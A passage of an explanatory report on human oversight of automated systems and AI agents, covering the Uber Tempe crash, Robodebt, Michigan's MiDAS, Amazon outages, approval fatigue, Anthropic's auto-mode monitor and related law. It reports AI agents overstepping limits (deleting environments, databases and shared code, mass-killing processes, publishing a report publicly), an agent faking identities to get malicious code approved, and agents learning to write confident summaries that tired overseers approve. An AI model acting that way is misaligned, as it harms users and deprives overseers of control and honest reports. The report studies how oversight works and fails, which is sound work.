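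The car was a Volvo fitted with Uber's own driving software, which steered, braked and changed lanes along routes that Uber had mapped. Until the autumn of 2017, each car carried two operators. One sat in the driver's seat, watched the road and took over if necessary. The other sat alongside and recorded anything unusual on a laptop. Uber then installed a tablet that let the operator in the driver's seat record events with one or two touches, and removed the second operator. The company told investigators that this change allowed it to run more test cars.

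The tablet made the second operator's note-taking easier, but it couldn't replace her other work. The NTSB pointed out that a second person might also spot a hazard, and that her presence reminded the driver of her own responsibilities. Using the tablet also gave the remaining operator more to do and required her to look away from the road.

Uber had removed other protections as well. Volvo's collision warning and automatic emergency braking switched off whenever Uber's software was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not choose between conflicting commands. Uber had also limited emergency braking by its own software because it worried about false alarms. If avoiding a collision required very hard braking, the software delayed braking for one second without alerting the operator. If its maximum permitted braking could no longer prevent the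 collision after that second, it sounded an alert and began to slow the car gradually, rather than braking hard to reduce the impact.

Each of these decisions had a practical reason, but they all relied on the same operator, who by March 2018 was the backup for Volvo's braking, Uber's restricted braking and her missing colleague.

| Seconds before impact | Uber's software | The operator |
|---|---|---|
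| About 6 | Has not yet detected the pedestrian | Looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Detects the pedestrian and classifies her as a vehicle | Still looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switches between "vehicle" and "other" | Still looking down |
| 2.6 | Classifies her as a bicycle, but not in the car's path | Still looking down |
| 1.5 | Switches to "other", partly in the car's lane, and plans to steer around her | Still looking down |
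| 1.2 | Switches back to "bicycle", now in the car's path, and holds back braking for one second | Looks up about a second before impact |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans to slow gradually | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Disengages as the operator takes over | Starts to steer left |

The car hit the pedestrian at 39 mph, and the operator braked 0.7 seconds later. Each time the software changed its classification of the pedestrian, it discarded her earlier positions, which made her path harder to predict. Its designers also hadn't allowed for people crossing away from a crosswalk. Uber knew that people did this. Its training course used motorised dummies to prepare operators for jaywalkers, and its cars had driven this route about 50,000 times.

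The operator was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads, including once for 26.5 seconds on the stretch of road where the crash later happened. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice the pedestrian and react in time to prevent the crash.

#### Who was watching the operators?

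Uber's cars had cameras pointing at the operators, but supervisors said they rarely watched the recordings. Uber couldn't document how often they watched them, and said checks usually followed a report of misconduct. Between April 2017 and February 2018, the company caught 18 operators breaking its phone policy. It dismissed nine and retrained the others. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed recordings of the operator in the Tempe crash, who had received a reward for her performance in the last quarter of 2017.

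Uber encouraged operators to report each other's violations, but once operators worked alone, no colleague was in the car to see them using a phone. Because reports prompted most video checks, removing the second operator probably weakened those checks too.

The Tempe centre had 16 supervisors for 254 operators, or about 16 operators each. A supervisor could have watched ten minutes of video from each of them every week in less than three hours. If this operator's other shifts resembled her last one, almost any ten minutes would have revealed the problem.

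#### What the investigators concluded

The NTSB gave the probable cause as the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system because her phone distracted her. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators and lack of measures against automation complacency as contributing factors, and attributed all of them to an inadequate safety culture. Uber's self-driving division had over 1,000 staff but no safety department. Its head of operations was also its safety manager, despite having no experience in safety management. The NTSB also cited Arizona's weak oversight of testing and the pedestrian's decision to cross where she did, possibly because drugs had impaired her judgement.

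According to the NTSB, removing the second operator reduced the protection against a crash. A second operator would not necessarily have prevented this one, because she might have been looking at her laptop. The better argument for keeping a second operator is that people are less likely to watch television at work with a colleague beside them. Comparing phone violations before and after the change, adjusting for how many recordings managers watched, would help test this.

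The NTSB called the operator's distraction a typical effect of automation complacency. The show was already playing before the car reached a public road, so the car's good driving that evening can't have first tempted her to look away. But she had completed the route 73 times in self-driving mode since her training, and she may have learned from those trips that she could look away without consequ
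ence. The cause matters to an employer because the prospect of a video check might deter someone who breaks a rule deliberately, but would do less to stop someone's attention from drifting.

A technical fix alone might have been enough. In Volvo's simulations, its own emergency braking prevented the collision in 17 of 20 variations and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in that result and assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. But when Thatcham Research, a British organisation, reproduced the situation on a closed course with a crash dummy, a standard Volvo of the same model either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly.

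Uber resumed testing that December with two operators, and made the second responsible for watching the road as well as taking notes. If an operator looked away for several seconds, new cameras alerted them and sent a report to a supervisor. Uber also kept Volvo's emergency braking on, and stopped its own software from suppressing its response in emergencies.

### Robodebt

An attentive overseer could probably have corrected the software's mistake in Tempe, but in Australia's Robodebt scheme the government had chosen a faulty rule, so an overseer who applied it correctly would have made the same mistake as the software.

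Robodebt began in 2015 as an attempt to recover supposed overpayments to welfare recipients dating back to the 2010–11 financial year. Recipients had to report their income every fortnight. The Department of Human Services looked for overpayments using tax data and averaged people's annual income, according to Information Age, an Australian technology magazine.

Suppose a man earns $26,000 in six months of work, then loses his job and claims benefits for the other six. His income averages $1,000 a fortnight over the year's 26 fortnights. He truthfully reports earning nothing in each of his 13 fortnights on benefits, but the average makes it look as if he hid $1,000 each time.

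Just before Christmas 2016, the scheme was sending more than 20,000 automated notices a week, according to LSJ, an Australian legal magazine. Spending half an hour on each would have required 250 full-time staff. Automation can therefore end individual checks even when an employer dismisses nobody.

A caseworker who asked the man for his payslips could have seen that he had reported his income correctly, but one who checked only the arithmetic would have confirmed the debt.

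Some staff had doubts about the robodebt scheme before it began. *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report* (Macdonald, 2023) describes how Tenille Collins, an assistant director in the department's compliance branch, objected in 2014 that nobody had tested the proposal with "policy, legal or external stakeholders". Jason Ryman, a director, shared her reservations but felt under time pressure to push the proposal forward. Other public servants said they felt silenced when they raised concerns, and some left the public service, so the department could lose its internal critics without cutting jobs.

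The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry, concluded in its July 2023 report that the scheme's calculations were inaccurate and broke the law on how to work out a recipient's income. By then the government had settled a class action and reduced to zero every debt based wholly or partly on income averaging, according to the *Robodebt Royal Commision Overview of Final Report* (2024) from APRA, Australia's financial regulator. Some of the people with these debts may have been overpaid, but averaging couldn't establish whether they had been, or by how much.

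The unlawful method explains more of the harm than any shortage of reviewers. More caseworkers might have made the scheme slower and smaller, but it would have remained unlawful as long as it used the averaging rule. Contact with staff could still protect people in other ways. The Royal Commission recommended, for example, that staff speak to a recipient before removing a vulnerability marker from their file. The Australian Government accepted all 56 of the Commission's recommendations, some only in principle.

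### Michigan's fraud findings

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency used a computer system called MiDAS to decide whether people had claimed benefits fraudulently. According to Bridge Michigan, a local news organisation, the system was designed to operate without human oversight. Between late 2013 and mid-2015, it flagged 53,633 cases as fraud. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported that the state reviewed some of these cases and found that the system had been wrong in 93% of them.

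The 93% applies to decisions made by the computer, according to the Associated Press (2017). It shows that somebody needed to check these decisions, but not that the agency's caseworkers would have caught the errors. Showing that would require a comparison with similar cases that caseworkers had also examined at the time. Even then, caseworkers might have made more mistakes than the computer only because the agency gave them the most doubtful cases.

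The state's review is some evidence that people could have done better, because the reviewers rejected nearly all the findings they examined. But they had good reason to be suspicious, since the state auditor had already reported in February 2016 that only 8% of appeals ended with the fraud finding upheld, according to Open Minds' *Michigan’s Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017). If a new computer system had sent the same accusations to a caseworker with hundreds of others waiting, the caseworker might have approved many of them.

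As at naviHealth, the results of appeals don't give the error rate for all decisions, and some people never had a proper chance to appeal. The agency had let a computer accuse people of fraud without a human check. In April 2016 the auditor found that the agency had failed to give people adequate notice of these accusations in 2014, which prevented them from appealing in time. This made it harder for them to reach a person who could correct a mistake.

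The State of Michigan's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) reports that in 5% of the reversed fraud determinations, the agency had not overpaid the claimant at all. In the other cases, clearing the claimant of fraud did not necessarily mean that the original payment was correct. A caseworker would therefore have had to consider whether the claimant had been dishonest, as well as check the amount.

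The agency also had problems beyond MiDAS. State auditors had criticised it at least five times since 2011, including for failing to pursue employers who owed money. It might therefore have supervised the computer badly even if it had assigned people to the task. Michigan agreed to extensive reforms of the system in 2017 and later chose the consulting firm Deloitte to replace it under a $78 million contract.

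### Amazon's outages

Recent outages at Amazon have renewed debate over whether a company can automate work and cut staff without losing important checks. Amazon has encouraged its engineers to use AI tools to write and change software. It also cut about 14,000 corporate jobs in October 2025, mostly in middle management, and another 16,000 in January 2026, according to *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026).

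In March 2026, Amazon's shopping site and app went down for nearly six hours, and customers couldn't complete purchases or see prices. The Financial Times' *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages* quoted an internal briefing note that described a "trend of incidents". The contributing factors listed in the note included "Gen-AI assisted changes" and new uses of generative AI for which safeguards were not yet fully established. Roytburg writes that a reference to AI-assisted changes disappeared from the document before staff met to discuss it.

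Amazon disputes this account, saying that only one of the recent incidents involved AI tools and that none involved code written by AI. In that incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki, and Amazon's systems then let the mistake spread further than they should have.

An experienced colleague might have recognised that the advice was out of date. A company that loses people who know its older systems could suffer in this way, but nobody has shown that job cuts left the wiki outdated or the engineer without help.

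The evidence about missing checks is more direct. Some failures involved teams that lacked or bypassed a rule requiring two people to authorise a code change, according to an internal account summarised in Briefly's *Millions of lost orders, website errors, and 'sharp edges'*. A team can skip such a rule even when it has plenty of staff. Other causes in the account were damaged data that took hours to repair and systems that let a faulty update spread widely.

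An earlier incident at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, led to a similar dispute. In December 2025, engineers allowed an AI coding tool called Kiro to make changes, and it deleted and recreated the environment it was working in. The Financial Times reported that this interrupted a customer cost calculator for 13 hours. Amazon attributes the interruption to a user's mistake in setting access permissions, which it says could have happened with any tool, and says that only one service in one of 39 regions was affected. Both accounts can be true, because the permissions mistake would explain why Kiro was able to make the changes. Amazon has since required another employee's review before anyone gets access to live systems.

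The strongest claim that job cuts mattered comes from several Amazon engineers, who told the Financial Times that their units had to deal with more incidents requiring a rapid response each day because of the cuts. Amazon disputes that the cuts increased outages. The engineers saw the work first-hand, but they may resent the loss of their colleagues, and they can't easily separate the effect of fewer staff from that of new tools or more frequent changes.

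According to Amazon's internal account, the trend began in the third quarter of 2025, before the October cuts, so those cuts can't have started it. They could still have made it worse, and Amazon had already cut more than 27,000 jobs in 2022 and 2023. To test the engineers' claim, Amazon could compare incidents in teams that lost many people with those in teams that lost few, allowing for how much each team used AI tools and how often it changed its code.

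After the March outages, Amazon announced a 90-day "code safety reset" for 335 critical systems, according to the Indian broadcaster NDTV, citing Business Insider. Engineers had to document each change and get two reviews before releasing it. The Financial Times also reported that junior and mid-level engineers needed a senior colleague's approval for AI-assisted changes, but Amazon denies introducing new approval requirements for engineers who use AI tools. The denial could be consistent with the reported reset if the two reviews applied to all changes, whether or not an engineer had used AI.

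In December 2026, Amazon confirmed a further cut of fewer than 1,000 jobs in its Kindle, books, business-sales and human-resources divisions (Betz, 2026, *Amazon cuts white-collar jobs across Kindle, books and HR units*).

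## How do companies organise the supervision of AI agents?

Employees usually supervise the AI agents they use. A programmer who asks an agent to update a website may have to write standing instructions, such as a list of commands the agent can always run. She may also have to approve or refuse particular actions when the agent stops to ask, and check what it has produced. If she has several agents running, she decides which to look at next. Her employer influences all these tasks, since it can set everyone's default permissions, decide who else reviews the agents' work and choose how much output to expect from her.

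### More output than people can read

Some of the most detailed figures come from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and uses them heavily in its own work. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) report in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August the company's interactive agents were working six hours for every hour its employees worked. Even employees outside technical jobs would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced. They have turned instead to what the paper calls "meta-work", building tools that show what the agents are doing and monitoring the overall flow of work.

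The amount of supervision needed for an hour of an agent's work varies. The agent may spend the hour running one long test that needs no attention, or writing forty pages that somebody should read. The ratio of six to one suggests that employees can't watch their agents continuously, but it doesn't show how well they check the results. Anthropic is also an unusual employer, because its staff know the models well and the company benefits if agents look productive.

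*An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that 80% of the delays in Claude sessions come from agents waiting for human input. This is the waiting time that Cummings and Mitchell added to the fan-out formula. A manager who wants more output will try to reduce this waiting time, but it doesn't prove that staff are overloaded, since an agent that finishes a step at midnight may wait until morning however many people the company employs. The median Anthropic employee also spends 20% more time in meetings than a year ago, which leaves less of the day for answering agents.

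The work that people check is also changing. Economic research by Anthropic found that users of Claude Code, its programming agent, spend an average of 20 hours a week with it. Over seven months, the share of sessions spent on debugging fell by nearly half, and people increasingly used the agent to deploy and run code, analyse data and write documents. A wrong figure in an analysis can be harder to notice than a fault in a program, which often causes a crash.

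As agents spread through Anthropic, junior technical positions made up a smaller share of its hiring, and hiring managers gave more weight to autonomy and judgment relative to technical expertise. That makes sense for an employer that needs capable overseers now. But many people develop their judgment in junior jobs, so if other employers do the same, the next generation of overseers will have fewer places to learn.

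### Approval fatigue

Until August 2026, Claude Code by default asked the user's permission before running a command or changing a file. People who have to approve many such actions in a row check them less carefully, which is called approval fatigue. Suppose an agent asks 200 times a day and one command in 10,000 is dangerous. A user who reads each request for 15 seconds spends 50 minutes a day doing so and sees a dangerous command about once in ten working weeks. Most people would start approving requests faster long before they saw one.

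Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Earlier that year, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gave the figure as 93%. The two figures may describe different users and different models, so they don't establish a trend.

A high approval rate doesn't prove fatigue either. Anthropic accepts that most of the requests were probably for safe, routine commands, and if 97 in 100 were safe, approving 97% could be right. The company contrasts this with plans, which users reject 39% of the time when Claude presents them for approval. But people can reject a plan because they prefer a different approach, and plans are in ordinary language, while a permission request may show a command they can't interpret. The contrast suggests that users read plans, but it doesn't show that they should have refused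 more commands.

Anthropic tested whether people refuse commands they clearly should not approve. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study, without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, Anthropic changed the text of one permission request to a dangerous command, though approving it did no damage. The testers refused it only 13.6% of the time. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

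The decline fits approval fatigue, but fatigue can't be the whole explanation, because testers were approving more than four in five dangerous commands even early on. They worked in an environment built for the study, with none of their own code at risk, so missing a danger had almost no consequences for them and they had little reason to override the agent. The testers who had answered 50 requests before the dangerous one appeared may also have been clicking faster from the start.

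Many users avoid permission requests. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let the agent run certain commands without asking, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow practically anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off. The company Gusto told Anthropic that permission fatigue had been pushing its engineers towards doing this. An employer that requires approval for every command may therefore get less checking than one that requires approval for only a few.

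### Checks that can't reveal the fault

People with approval fatigue fail to check agents' work, but people who do check it can still miss defects. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 participants overseeing agents tested the code and looked over the results, but none of their checks could have revealed a hidden defect. They also sometimes misread the evidence they had. Their confidence was about the same in every task, although their success at finding defects varied substantially between tasks.

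Breaks and longer deadlines would do little for these participants because they needed to know which test to run. A manager couldn't have identified the problem by counting the tests they ran or asking how sure they felt. *Looks Fine to Me* recommends helping people notice when their evidence can't support the conclusion they are about to draw. For example, when an agent reports that all its tests passed, it could also list what the tests didn't cover.

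Checking every AI output is often a poor use of limited time. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave specialists in psychology and computer science 20 minutes to check an AI system's grading of 82 student answers, less than 15 seconds per answer. Participants often tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They were happier looking for points the AI tended to award wrongly, or concentrating on borderline cases.

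These are participants' impressions, but the choice they faced is common, as Ruth's sixty orders showed. An overseer of agents also needs to know which outputs to check, and that knowledge goes out of date whenever the supplier changes the model.

### Eight tutors over three months

Most experiments on oversight last an hour or two, so they can't show how the work feels after weeks of it. In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) followed eight university tutors for a three-month lecture period while an AI learning assistant helped 159 students with statistics exercises. Alongside teaching and grading, each tutor read anonymised conversations between students and the assistant and commented on the assistant's behaviour in at least five a week. One researcher sat in on the tutors' weekly meetings. The team also ran two workshops and four rounds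 of questionnaires, and changed the software for the last few weeks in response to the tutors' complaints.

The tutors found the workload tolerable and felt mostly free to do the task in their own way. They disliked its repetitiveness, and they had little contact with the students or with one another. They also couldn't see whether their comments had any effect.

Two of the changes to the software helped the tutors. A filter let them choose which conversations to concentrate on, which made the work more stimulating, and a feature for sharing conversations with colleagues gave them a sense of community. But they remained unsure whether their interventions mattered, with good reason. The team used their feedback to update the assistant only once, because the lecturer wanted to establish the quality of the feedback before exposing students to any changes based on it.

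Faas and colleagues conclude that better software can't give overseers a sense of impact if the organisation hasn't connected their comments to the system's behaviour. An employer could make that connection by telling overseers what happened to the problems they reported, including those the developers decided not to fix.

The study covered eight tutors in one course, too few to show how common these problems are. Five conversations a week is a light load, so the finding that the work was tolerable may not apply to someone who answers hundreds of requests a day. The study focused on how the tutors experienced the work and leaves open whether overseers who find the job dull miss more errors, though the vigilance research that Bainbridge drew on suggests that they would.

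### Proposals for supporting overseers

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh and Samir Passi argue that overseeing agents weakens the abilities the task requires. People who delegate work to agents get less practice at finding evidence and weighing alternatives, so they become worse at judging what the agents produce. Mitchell and her co-authors also describe a possible feedback loop. If developers treat approvals as a sign of success and train on them, agents may learn to write confident summaries that are easy to skim, because tired overseers approve those.

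They propose measures for both the developer and the deployer. The table lists some of them, with a cost that each would probably carry.

| Measure | How it works | Probable cost |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding first | The overseer records her own view before she sees the agent's | She does much of the work the agent was meant to save |
| Limits on autonomy | The agent does some things alone and must ask about others | Somebody has to keep the limits up to date |
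| Review in batches | The agent completes a unit of work and shows all the changes together | The review comes too late for actions that nobody can undo |
| Breaks and rotation | Overseers rest or change tasks before their attention fades | More staff, and more handovers |
| Practice without AI | Overseers regularly do the underlying task themselves | Slower output on those days |
| Separate roles | The person who approves the output doesn't benefit from approving it | A small team may have nobody independent |
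| Different incentives | Managers drop targets for volume and reward good oversight | Good oversight is harder to measure than volume |

An employer could also monitor the overseers. An overseer may have stopped checking if her reviews get shorter while her approval rate stays the same, or if they take no longer when the agent's work becomes more complicated. The employer could test this more directly by planting errors in the agent's output, and could give overseers who miss one a break or more training. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that such monitoring is workplace surveillance, and that employers could use the data in performance reviews. Overseers who know they are being timed can also leave a review open without reading it.

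One objection is that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. Mitchell and her co-authors reply that a search engine gives the user a page to judge, whereas an agent gives the user actions to authorise, often partway through a plan with many steps. They also address the objection that well-designed training will make agents so reliable that nobody needs to watch them, answering that this depends on advances nobody has yet demonstrated and that current rules require oversight anyway.

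The paper's claim that "oversight degrades the overseer" is stronger than the evidence for it. It cites a study that found weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, but writing an essay is very different from overseeing an agent. The colonoscopy studies are more relevant, but they don't settle whether doctors who work with AI lose skill. The paper also argues for its measures without testing them. Several are worth adopting even if skills don't fade, because a person can stop paying attention on her first day.

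### Amazon's case for automated checks

In June 2026 Eric Brandwine, a vice-president at Amazon Security, argued that human approval of agents' actions fails because people stop paying attention, according to The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing*. He compared them to new emergency-room staff, who run to every alarm at first but stop responding after enough false ones. Sociologists call this the normalisation of deviance, in which shortcuts that cause no immediate disaster gradually become the usual way of working.

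Amazon came to prefer automated rules about what agents may do because of two internal problems, according to Clubic's *Pourquoi Amazon ne veut plus d’humains pour surveiller certaines IA* (2026). The people approving actions became fatigued, and agents could keep pursuing a destructive way to reach a goal, such as deleting and recreating a database they had been asked to upgrade. Hembree (2026), in *Why Amazon Says Human-in-the-Loop AI Oversight Is Failing*, reports that explaining to an agent why an action would cause an outage worked much better than simply forbidding it.

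Brandwine's alternative is "accountability end to end". Amazon gives each agent its own identity and narrow permissions, and logs which employee the agent acted for. If the agent causes an outage, that employee is responsible even though nobody approved the individual step. Hembree notes that Amazon has a commercial interest in this argument, because it sells services for running agents and customers can run far more agents when a person doesn't have to approve each action.

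Anthropic, which also sells agents, has made a similar change. In its auto mode, a separate AI model checks each action and blocks those that look dangerous or go beyond what the user asked for. The company made this mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans in August, and in October announced the same default for most of its other Claude apps. Administrators at larger companies can set the mode for all their staff or turn it off.

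In the experiment with planted commands, auto mode blocked 937 of the 1,053, or 89%. The testers refused 143, only six of which auto mode had allowed. Having a person review every command as well would therefore have raised the total blocked to only 943. An employer who required this would interrupt staff very often for little gain, at least with overseers as inattentive as these testers. Someone who knows her own project and has something to lose might catch more.

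Anthropic's data from real use are harder to interpret. Among sessions its safety systems flagged in May and June, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions, so if the safety systems flagged auto-mode sessions more readily for minor problems, the 2.4% would look low even if serious harm was equally common in both modes.

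The two sides are closer than their slogans suggest. Mitchell and her co-authors also want automated checks to handle whatever needs no judgment, and Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Amazon added human reviews of code changes after its outages. In TechTarget's *The human in the loop is falling asleep* (2026), Tony Garcia, the security chief of a financial technology company, describes combining the two approaches. He is building agents that review other agents' work and pass on what needs human attention, using different models in adversarial roles. People still make the consequential or irreversible decisions.

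Companies have to decide which of an agent's actions need a person's attention. Asking for approval when an agent first gets access to a customer database, or before it permanently deletes something, lets reviewers concentrate on cases where a refusal would prevent real harm, instead of on the trivial matters that come with approving every command. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that Anthropic has warned policymakers against requiring manual approval of every action, which it says adds friction without necessarily making anyone safer. The company also trains its models to ask for confirmation when they are uncertain. As with Waymo's cars, this helps only if the agent recognises its uncertainty.

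A company that relies on a second reviewer also needs to verify who the reviewer is, because an agent could pose as a human. In a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, an agent created fake online identities and tried to persuade the person in charge of a software project to approve malicious code. The attempt failed, but Garcia warns that in a large organisation an unfamiliar name may be enough to get something signed off.

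One weakness of Brandwine's plan is that putting an employee's name in a log doesn't give her the power to prevent an outage. If her employer chose the agent, its permissions and the deadline, she could become what Elish calls a moral crumple zone. The arrangement is fairer if she can narrow the agent's permissions, refuse to run it and stop it when something looks wrong. Moore (2026) reports in *Get the foundation right* that Matt Garman, who runs Amazon's cloud business, said in November that AI safety can't rely on an "emergency brake". He is right, but a company with no plan for using one can end up like Knight Capital.

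### Who watches agents inside AI laboratories?

AI laboratories have agents working on the same systems that train their next models, so a mistake there can have serious consequences. Anthropic uses auto mode by default for all its own Claude Code work. In this mode, a model checks each potentially damaging action against the user's request and a list of rules before the action runs. If the model blocks the action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the agent must stop and a person takes over the approvals. According to Anthropic, if the agent is running with no user present, the software ends the process.

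In one internal case, Claude tried to shut down processes across about 2,000 groups of running programs and had prepared deletions that would have cut off hundreds of processors in the middle of training jobs. The check flagged the commands before they ran. In another case, an upload to an internal drive failed and Claude tried to publish the report on a public website instead. Anthropic chose these examples to promote the product, so they show what the check does but not how often staff need it.

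Anthropic keeps a log of agents' misbehaviour, including a case in which an agent misunderstood an instruction and deleted shared copies of code. It also tested its automated check on real actions that employees had refused or that someone had flagged later. If staff stop reviewing actions because the check does it for them, the company will have fewer such cases to learn from and may need to assign some people to review a sample.

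Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that laboratories publish how well they oversee their agents' actions, how much of their research AI performs, and how they divide their computing power. The company gives its own figures. It also plans to bring in evaluators from several outside organisations to verify its safety practices and report incidents, with access similar to that of its internal risk teams. A laboratory that measures its own oversight can choose measures that make it look good, so the evaluators will be most useful if they can publish findings that the company dislikes.

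OpenAI now monitors every reinforcement learning run of its most capable models, though some of its training runs went unmonitored until 2026, according to its *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026).

### The dismissals at OpenAI

People have to decide what a monitor's alert means, and they may disagree with their managers about it. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". The company said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information, according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

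The researchers dispute this account and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models. He said that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared that communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

The researchers' fear could be justified even if OpenAI's account is accurate. A company has legitimate reasons to protect confidential information, but enforcing the rules can frighten employees who haven't broken any. Colleagues who haven't seen the evidence have to guess why people were dismissed. If they think the reason was criticism or contact with an evaluator, they will want to be surer of a problem before they mention it, even if the company didn't intend that. Neither account shows how many have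 become more cautious.

OpenAI says the three broke its rules, and they say they were doing their jobs, so a promise of just culture wouldn't settle the dispute. A written policy that set out what staff may tell outside evaluators, and named someone to decide doubtful cases before anyone speaks, would leave staff with less to guess about.

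## What does the law require of organisations that rely on human oversight?

Employers write most of the rules that overseers work under, but governments have begun to set minimum requirements. Most of these requirements cover the overseer's competence and authority. Far fewer cover how many overseers an employer needs or what happens to someone who overrides the system.

The broadest law is the EU's AI Act, which divides responsibility for oversight between the company that builds a high-risk system and the organisation that uses it. Under Article 14, the builder must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. They must be able to understand the system's limits, notice when it malfunctions, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system safely. The builder must also help them stay aware of automation bias.

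Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support" (European Commission, *Article 26*). The deployer must also monitor the system, keep the logs it controls for at least six months, and tell workers before using such a system at their workplace. If it has reason to think the system endangers people's health, safety or rights, it must suspend use and inform the builder and the regulator.

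These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them because the technical standards that builders needed were late. The amendments that delayed them came into force on 27 July, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new start dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as hiring, education and access to essential services, and 2 August 2028 for systems built into products that EU safety law already covers.

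McClune (2026), in *AI's human in the loop means you*, complains that nobody explains how to provide such an overseer or enforces the requirement. The complaint about enforcement will be weaker once the duties apply, because a deployer that breaches Article 26 can then be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover. The complaint about explanation is harder to answer, because Article 26 contains no guidance on how many cases an hour one person can properly check.

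### Competence and training

Article 26 requires training for overseers of high-risk systems but does not require them to practise on the system's failures. The EU has relaxed its requirement for staff who use other AI systems. Article 4 used to oblige builders and deployers to ensure that their staff had sufficient "AI literacy", but since July they have only had to take measures to support its development. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026) explains that the stricter duty did not suit every organisation and was a particular burden on small ones.

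The change may matter little for catching errors. In Puppart and Aru's experiment, a short lesson about ChatGPT did not clearly reduce students' acceptance of wrong answers. The EDPS gives more specific advice in its 2025 paper on oversight, which recommends showing overseers a sample of the system's failures, teaching them how to respond to the common ones, and telling them which kind of mistake does more harm. For example, a bank might worry about blocking legitimate payments, while a cancer clinic worries more about missing tumours. The paper is guidance and states that it does not interpret the law, so ignoring it is not in itself a breach.

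Under American rules in force since January 2024, a Medicare Advantage insurer cannot refuse care as medically unnecessary until a physician or other health professional with expertise in the relevant field has reviewed the decision, according to KFF Health News' *Feds Rein In Use of Predictive Software That Limits Care*. The insurer must also consider the patient's own circumstances and cannot rely on an algorithm that ignores them. In February 2024, the Medicare agency added in guidance that an algorithm may help predict how long a patient will need care, but that the prediction alone cannot justify ending it.

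KFF Health News describes the kind of refusal that prompted these rules. Judith Sullivan, aged 76, was recovering from major surgery when UnitedHealthcare stopped paying for her nursing home. She could not climb the stairs to her front door and had a wound that needed a new dressing every day. The refusal notice mentioned neither. She stayed another 18 days at a cost of more than $10,000, and a judge later sided with the insurer.

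UnitedHealthcare said its practices were already consistent with the new rules. David Lipschutz of the Center for Medicare Advocacy was concerned that the rules specified no penalties, though the agency promised audits and said it could fine insurers or stop them enrolling patients. The requirements also concern the person who signs the refusal, but do not mention targets like naviHealth's for the staff who advise that person.

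### Authority to change the outcome

A reviewer's authority can also determine whether a law applies. Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data-protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to solely automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects, such as the refusal of a loan. There are exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or made with the person's explicit consent. A company that relies on a contract or consent must still let the person ask for human intervention and contest the decision.

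A company cannot avoid Article 22 of the GDPR by having someone just sign off the computer's decisions. European data-protection regulators wrote in guidelines finalised in 2018 that human involvement must be more than a token gesture. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data.

The leading judgment concerns SCHUFA, a German credit agency that scores people on how likely they are to repay a loan. A person refused credit asked SCHUFA for information about their score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied scores and that lenders made the decisions. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that banks almost always refused a loan when the score was low. The judges wanted to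 close a gap in which the agency could say it had decided nothing, while the bank could not explain the score.

The judgment does not specify how much reliance is too much. The EDPS mentions an audit which found that Spanish police followed the recommendations of VioGén, a system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, in 95% of cases. As with the Polish clerks' low override rate, it is impossible to tell from that figure alone whether anyone checked the recommendations. The EDPS advises deployers to treat a system as if it were making the decisions when people rely heavily on its recommendations.

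California's privacy regulations on automated decisions, which take effect on 1 January 2027, include a test for human involvement. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, explains that the reviewer must know how to interpret the output, analyse it along with any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. If the reviewer meets all three conditions, the system falls outside the rules. Otherwise, the business must generally let people opt out of the automated decision or appeal to a person who can overturn it.

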